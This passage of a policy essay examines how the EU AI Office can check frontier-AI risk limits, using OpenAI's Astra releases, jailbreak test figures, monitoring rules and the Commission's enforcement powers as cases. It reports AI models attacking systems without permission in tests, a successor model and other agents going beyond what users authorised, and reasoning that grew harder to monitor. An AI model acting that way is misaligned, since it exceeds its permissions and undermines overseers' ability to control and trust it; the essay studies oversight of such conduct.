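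In the same post, OpenAI admits that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, and had not monitored every training run or use of a model with tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. (Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward.) The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The Code does not oblige other companies to copy this safeguard just because OpenAI has shown that it is affordable.

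### Were Astra's safeguards enough?

When OpenAI released Astra in September, it initially limited the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to extend access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Restricting access makes sense because people who repair software need many of the same abilities as those who attack it, but it also means the safety argument depends partly on vetting users. GovAI found that biological evaluations cover trusted-access programmes less consistently than ordinary public use, and the same gap in cyber testing would matter a great deal for Astra.

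For ordinary users, OpenAI relied on several layers of protection. In its jailbreak tests, Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 59% chance of getting at least one answer from Astra in ten tries. The real chance should be lower, because separate classifiers are supposed to catch many of those answers and OpenAI can investigate suspicious accounts. But each success with Astra could do more damage than one with Sol.

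OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack systems without permission. It gave them very hard tasks from the evaluation involved in the Hugging Face incident and left tempting targets nearby. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, but Astra never did. This is encouraging, though it doesn't prove that Astra never would. If OpenAI ran 100 tests, a model that makes such attempts 1% of the time could easily have made none.

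On this evidence, OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". That may well be correct, but the framework sets no minimum refusal rate, so an outsider cannot check the 91.5% against a limit chosen beforehand. The tier required strong safeguards, and OpenAI had to decide how strong while it was preparing to sell the model.

Measure 4.2 covers development and use as well as release, so it would have required OpenAI to find the risks acceptable both for the Astra work it continued in August and for the version it sold in September. A signatory must also act when it can foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable. The partial pause on 7 August fits that duty reasonably well.

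OpenAI's published cyber tiers stop at Tier 3, which Astra appears to have reached. The Code requires a tier that the model has not reached, so Astra's release meant that OpenAI needed a fourth in its Framework. The AI Office would learn from that tier which abilities OpenAI considers too dangerous for Astra's present safeguards. If the tier is vague, the next model could pass fairly easily.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes a broader revision of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says it will "evolve" the framework to bring monitoring, alignment (making models behave as their developers intend) and security together across training and deployment. OpenAI announced this after Astra came close to the Critical threshold and before deciding to release the model, but it made the release decision under the existing framework. Rules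 that a company can change in response to an incident are better than rules it cannot change, but it is hard to tell whether a revised rule is stricter overall, especially when the old one did not specify how much risk could remain.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved a planned October release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what its users had authorised. OpenAI confirmed in its November post that it was holding the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

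This is the clearest of the three cases in which a company gave something up. OpenAI had a newer model, a planned launch date and competitors releasing their own models, but it did not go ahead. It could easily have adjusted its standards to fit the launch schedule, which suggests that it does not always do so.

However, OpenAI apparently based its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra on its demand for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour, not on one of its published tiers. It had announced this stricter standard on 18 August, after the Hugging Face incident but before it shelved the model. OpenAI's loss-of-control tiers describe what a model can do, such as evading monitoring or working alone for long periods, whereas exceeding instructions is a problem of behaviour that a model could have at any tier.

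Measure 4.2 would require the same result if OpenAI judged the risk unacceptable. OpenAI would also have to consider whether its employees could keep using the model, since an agent that goes beyond its limits can cause damage before anyone outside the company has access. The Code lets providers define risk tiers by a model's tendencies as well as its capabilities, so OpenAI could turn the August standard into a formal criterion and submit it to the AI Office.

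The contrast with the previous version also shows that a good result for one model can't be relied on for the next unless someone repeats the test. On 1 September, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date and reported that it was much better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Within a month, Reuters reported that the next version had failed to stay within its scope.

OpenAI has since adopted some of the terms and structure of industrial safety. It says it now writes safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before release to the public. These reviews resemble the hold points in the construction of a nuclear plant, where the operator has to stop until ONR consents, but OpenAI's reviewers are its own advisory group and a committee of its governing board. OpenAI also runs training without live internet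 access and has its own strongest models try to break out of the isolated systems.

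## What the AI Office can check and overrule

A company that has signed the Code does not need permission to release a model in the EU. The AI Office can question the company's reasoning and, in serious cases, the Commission can order the company to add safeguards or withdraw the model. This will usually happen after customers have started using the model, whereas a British nuclear or offshore operator needs a regulator's acceptance or consent before starting operations.

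### One week to read a Framework

Under the European Commission's text of the Code, a company must confirm its Framework at least two weeks before it releases a model. A company that released its first model on Monday 5 October 2026 would have had these deadlines:

| Step | Latest date |
|---|---|
| Company confirms its Framework | 21 September |
| AI Office receives the Framework | 28 September |
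| Company releases the model and sends the Model Report or an interim one | 5 October |
| AI Office receives the full Model Report after an interim one | 26 October |

The Office would have had the Framework for a week before the release, but might not have received the full Model Report until three weeks after it.

A newcomer should normally have to act sooner than this. The Act requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached, or will reach, the compute threshold for systemic risk. The Code then gives the company four weeks to confirm a Framework. A model can pass the threshold during training, months before release, so the Office may have much longer than a week to read the Framework.

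An established signatory already has a Framework, so how soon the Office learns of changes matters more. The company must send the Office an update within five business days of confirming it, but the two-week rule does not clearly apply to updates. The company could loosen a risk tier on a Friday, release the model on Monday and send the new text at the end of that week. It might not miss a deadline by doing this, though it would have to explain the change in a changelog and the timing would look bad.

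The delay matters because withdrawing a model is harder than holding it back. Other companies may already have built products on it. If the developer has published the model's parameters, nobody can recall the copies.

### The powers in force since August 2026

The powers that the Commission gained on 2 August 2026, and exercises through the AI Office, partly make up for the short notice. The mildest is the power to request information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, a page with the official text, the Commission can request the documents that the Act requires a provider to draw up, and anything else it needs to assess compliance. It must state its purpose, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Office could use Article 91 to ask for things that a Model Report need not contain, such as the safeguards a company considered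 and rejected, or the probability of disaster it had in mind when it set a tier.

If documents are not enough, Article 92 lets the Office test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The Office can also run tests to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of outside experts who advise it. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, makes this power strong on paper. The Commission can demand a model's source code, its parameters and access to the computers that run it, and can ask for more access than the company's own staff have. It can also make the company switch off any logs that would record the testers' work. When the Commission judges whether an expert is independent, it must consider any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months.

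Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a company add safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The company may offer its own commitments instead, which the Commission can make binding. A company that refuses a request risks a fine under Article 101. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined €1.5 billion. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing to the preliminary findings.

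Article 5 of the implementing act comes closest to a British hold point. In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It needs an urgent reason, such as a threat of serious harm to health, and evidence that on its face suggests a breach of the Act. Unlike a British reactor, which stays shut until the operator has made its case, an AI model can go on sale unless the Commission makes a case against it. The Commission may have little evidence at that stage, because the company does not have to send its Model Report before release.

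### Could the Office reject a limit as too lax?

Suppose a company accepts up to a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance that its model enables an attack that kills thousands of people. It defends the figure at length, tests the model honestly and finds that the risk is below its limit, with a margin. The Office could easily make a case against a company that ignored its own limit, but the Office's power to object to the limit itself is much less clear.

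The Office's best argument rests on Article 55 of the Act, which obliges the company to mitigate systemic risk whatever its Framework contains. A company that tolerates a very high risk has arguably not mitigated it. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so the Commission could find that the company failed to mitigate the risk even if it kept every commitment in the Code.

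The Office could also argue from the Code. Measure 4.1 requires the company to justify its criteria, so a company that justifies a limit poorly has not followed the Code. When a company reviews its Framework under Measure 1.3, it must ask whether its processes are "appropriate for the systemic risks" of its models, which is a harder question than whether it has followed them. EU judges also prefer readings that give a rule practical effect, and the duty to justify the criteria would have no practical effect if "acceptable" meant whatever the company had written.

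The Commission might not need to show that the company's criteria for acceptable risk were wrong. Article 93 lets it demand safeguards once its own evaluation has raised a serious and well-founded concern about systemic risk, and does not require it to mention the criteria.

The company would reply that neither the Act nor the Code contains a limit that it has exceeded. The drafters removed the compulsory "unacceptable" tier and the instruction, in the same measure, to align criteria with AI Office guidance, and the Commission then endorsed the Code. EU law also requires a rule to be clear before an authority punishes anyone for breaking it. A company could hardly have known that 1 in 1,000 was too high when no authority had published a figure. Because EU measures must be proportionate, the Commission also could not order a withdrawal if a milder step would deal with the danger.

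The Commission can probably reject a limit that nobody could reasonably defend, and can demand more safeguards for a model it has found dangerous. It would have much more trouble fining a company for setting a limit of 1 in 1,000 when the Office would have preferred 1 in 10,000. The Office could remove much of this difficulty by publishing guidance first.

The Office may have more discretion over companies that have not signed the Code. Under Article 55, a provider that relies on neither the Code nor a harmonised standard must show the Commission that it has other "adequate" means of complying. The Commission would have to decide what is adequate, and GovAI notes that the Code informs this judgement. The Commission could therefore examine Meta's limits more closely than a signatory's.

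### The first requests

The Commission used its Article 91 power to request information within a month of gaining it. A law firm's article on Mondaq dates the first requests to 29 August 2026, but *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, dates them to 24 August. The earlier date is probably right, since 29 August was a Saturday.

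Some questions concerned safety, security, the use of independent evaluators and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the Office. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) says instead that the safety questions went to more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones. Mondaq's version fits better with the small number of companies thought to have models with systemic risk. The Commission did not name the recipients.

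According to Mätzler, the letters were titled "Simple request for information". For certain AI systems, the Office can send a simple request that the recipient is free to ignore, but Article 91 obliges the provider of a general-purpose model to answer.

None of these accounts mentions acceptance criteria. The Office apparently began by asking whether companies had the required procedures, which is easier to establish than whether they had chosen the right limits. That order seems sensible, because a limit is of little use if nobody has tested the model properly.

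The Commission took a sharper tone in September. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the technology site Heise, reported that a spokesman said it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control. He was responding to incidents in which AI agents had gone beyond the limits of their tests.

On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about these incidents. According to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, it asked how many there had been, what had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had changed their practices. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Portuguese journalists that companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still did not have complete information. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she thought the companies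 themselves did not always know what their agents were doing.

That is a serious weakness for a regulator that has to judge safety margins. A company's margin should allow for failing safeguards, and the Office can't tell whether it is large enough without knowing how often they fail. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying that the first step is always a request for information and that investigations are also possible, though she did not announce one.

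The Office has other ways to learn what companies leave out. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* describes new tools for complaints and whistleblowers. Businesses that build on a model can also complain formally about its provider. A whistleblower would be the most likely source of evidence that a company had moved a limit to fit a launch date, since the company would presumably give a more acceptable reason in its official changelog.

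### Interpretation without a ruling

The Office can also influence companies by telling them how it reads the Code. At the July 2026 meeting where it restricted marginal-risk clauses to exceptional circumstances, it also discussed monitoring under Measure 3.5. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that companies can analyse how people use a model and use the results at several stages of the risk assessment. If a company had accepted a model's risk because it assumed few people would try to misuse the model, this data could show that the assumption was wrong.

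In October 2026 the European Commission published its report on Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The report interprets the commitment from the ordinary meaning of its words, the surrounding law and its purpose. It also compares the measures with best practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with recommendations.

The Commission does not appear to have published a similar report on Commitment 4, where the need for one is greater. The same methods would produce awkward results there. The ordinary meaning of "acceptable" settles little. In the surrounding law, the offshore directive defines an acceptable risk by gross disproportion, while Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to do whatever is technically feasible. Practice in other industries includes the published limits of British nuclear regulation, so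 the report would have to recommend an outside limit on AI risk or explain why AI should be an exception.

The Office has done more work on who tests the models. In July, it presented a scoring system for outside evaluators to experts from 19 organisations, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The system would score evaluators on their expertise and their independence from the provider's financial, managerial and operational influence. If the Office adopts it, a company will find it harder to satisfy the Code by hiring a consultant biased in its favour.

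The next step may be to put evaluators inside the companies. The Office invited experts to a January 2027 workshop on "embedded" evaluation in the European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November. In this kind of evaluation, outsiders get employee-like access to a company's models, staff and documents over a long period. The Office asked whether these evaluators should see models that the company uses only internally, and on what grounds a company could delay or redact their findings.

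Hungary has proposed going further and placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories. Unlike embedded evaluators, who would be independent of both the company and the Commission, an EU team would presumably report directly to the regulator. It could see a dangerous model before release and supply the evidence the Commission needs for an interim order. The company would still not need approval to release a model unless the law changed.

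### Judgements that look like measurements

*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that better access probably won't be enough, because the Office is enforcing definitions it has little power over. Providers decide what counts as safe, when a test is conclusive and when to stop testing. They don't have to identify these decisions as value judgements, so outsiders tend to mistake them for technical facts.

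In one of her examples, OpenAI counted Astra's refusals in capability tests as successes, assuming the model could have done the tasks. This was the cautious choice, but another company could choose differently. Suppose a model completes 30 of 100 hacking tasks, fails 30 and refuses 40. It scores 70% if refusals count as successes and 30% if they count as failures. If a tier begins at 50%, the same model would reach it at one company but not at another.

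Her other example from Astra is harder to resolve by counting differently. OpenAI found that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model anyway. The company treated the model's alignment as the main safeguard and said it would not accept a further loss of monitoring. More research could make measurements of the loss more accurate, but somebody would still have to decide how much loss to accept.

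Martino Lena wants the next version of the Code to include a public list, owned by the Office, of the points in a model's life where companies have to make such judgements. Each company would record what it chose and why. The Office could then see which companies' choices regularly differed from the others' and ask those companies to explain.

She overstates the Code's legal effect when she writes that signing it creates a presumption of compliance. She also accepts that companies must already justify their acceptance criteria, so her complaint applies more fully to other choices. But the Code does not specify what an adequate justification must contain, and her list would restore some of the comparability lost with the common scale in the second draft. The list would not give the Office a reason to call any particular choice wrong, and she does not claim that it would.

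The Commission presents its position as stronger than this. In October Virkkunen said that the EU had enough tools to deal with AI systems that escape control, and that the Act's rules cover a model's whole life cycle. According to etailment, the Commission is also building secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on what companies report. The Office could use these to rerun the hacking test and decide for itself how to count refusals, but it would still need another way to decide how much risk to accept once it had the score.

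### Who has the most influence on the limit

For now, company boards and executives have the most influence over how much risk is acceptable, because they set the limit and it stands unless someone with the power to object does so. The AI Office may have only a few days to object before a release, and its first questions seem to have been about matters other than the limit.

The Code defines "best practice" by what providers accept among themselves. Other signatories' stricter limits could also make a company's lax limit harder to defend, because the Office can compare their Frameworks. Without an official figure, that comparison would probably be the Office's most effective argument, though a company can always answer that its models or safeguards are different.

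The Scientific Panel has 60 members and can prompt an investigation, but it cannot order a company to do anything. Its influence will depend on whether the Commission asks it about risk limits as well as testing methods. Virkkunen has mentioned the panel's recommendations together with guidance on how companies should evaluate their models and how long evaluations should take. If the panel said publicly that a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of mass death was too high, the Commission could hardly endorse a Framework that accepted it. External evaluators have less scope to say what risk is too high, because companies normally hire them to find out what a model can do.

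Standards bodies could end up with more influence than either the AI Office or the companies. A company that followed a European harmonised standard would be presumed to comply with the obligations it covers, and the standard could include a numerical limit or a common scale. But industry helps to write such standards, so companies might have almost as much say over the limit as they do now. The Commission could make this less likely by specifying in its request to the standards bodies how much risk the standard may allow.

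The EU courts would ultimately decide what Article 55 means. A company could ask them to annul an order or a fine, and they can also change the amount of a fine. They usually leave complex technical judgements to the Commission unless it has made an obvious mistake, so they are unlikely to set a figure for acceptable risk themselves. They might also decide a case without settling what Article 55 requires, just as they never decided in the Commission's case against the UK whether employers could weigh cost against safety.
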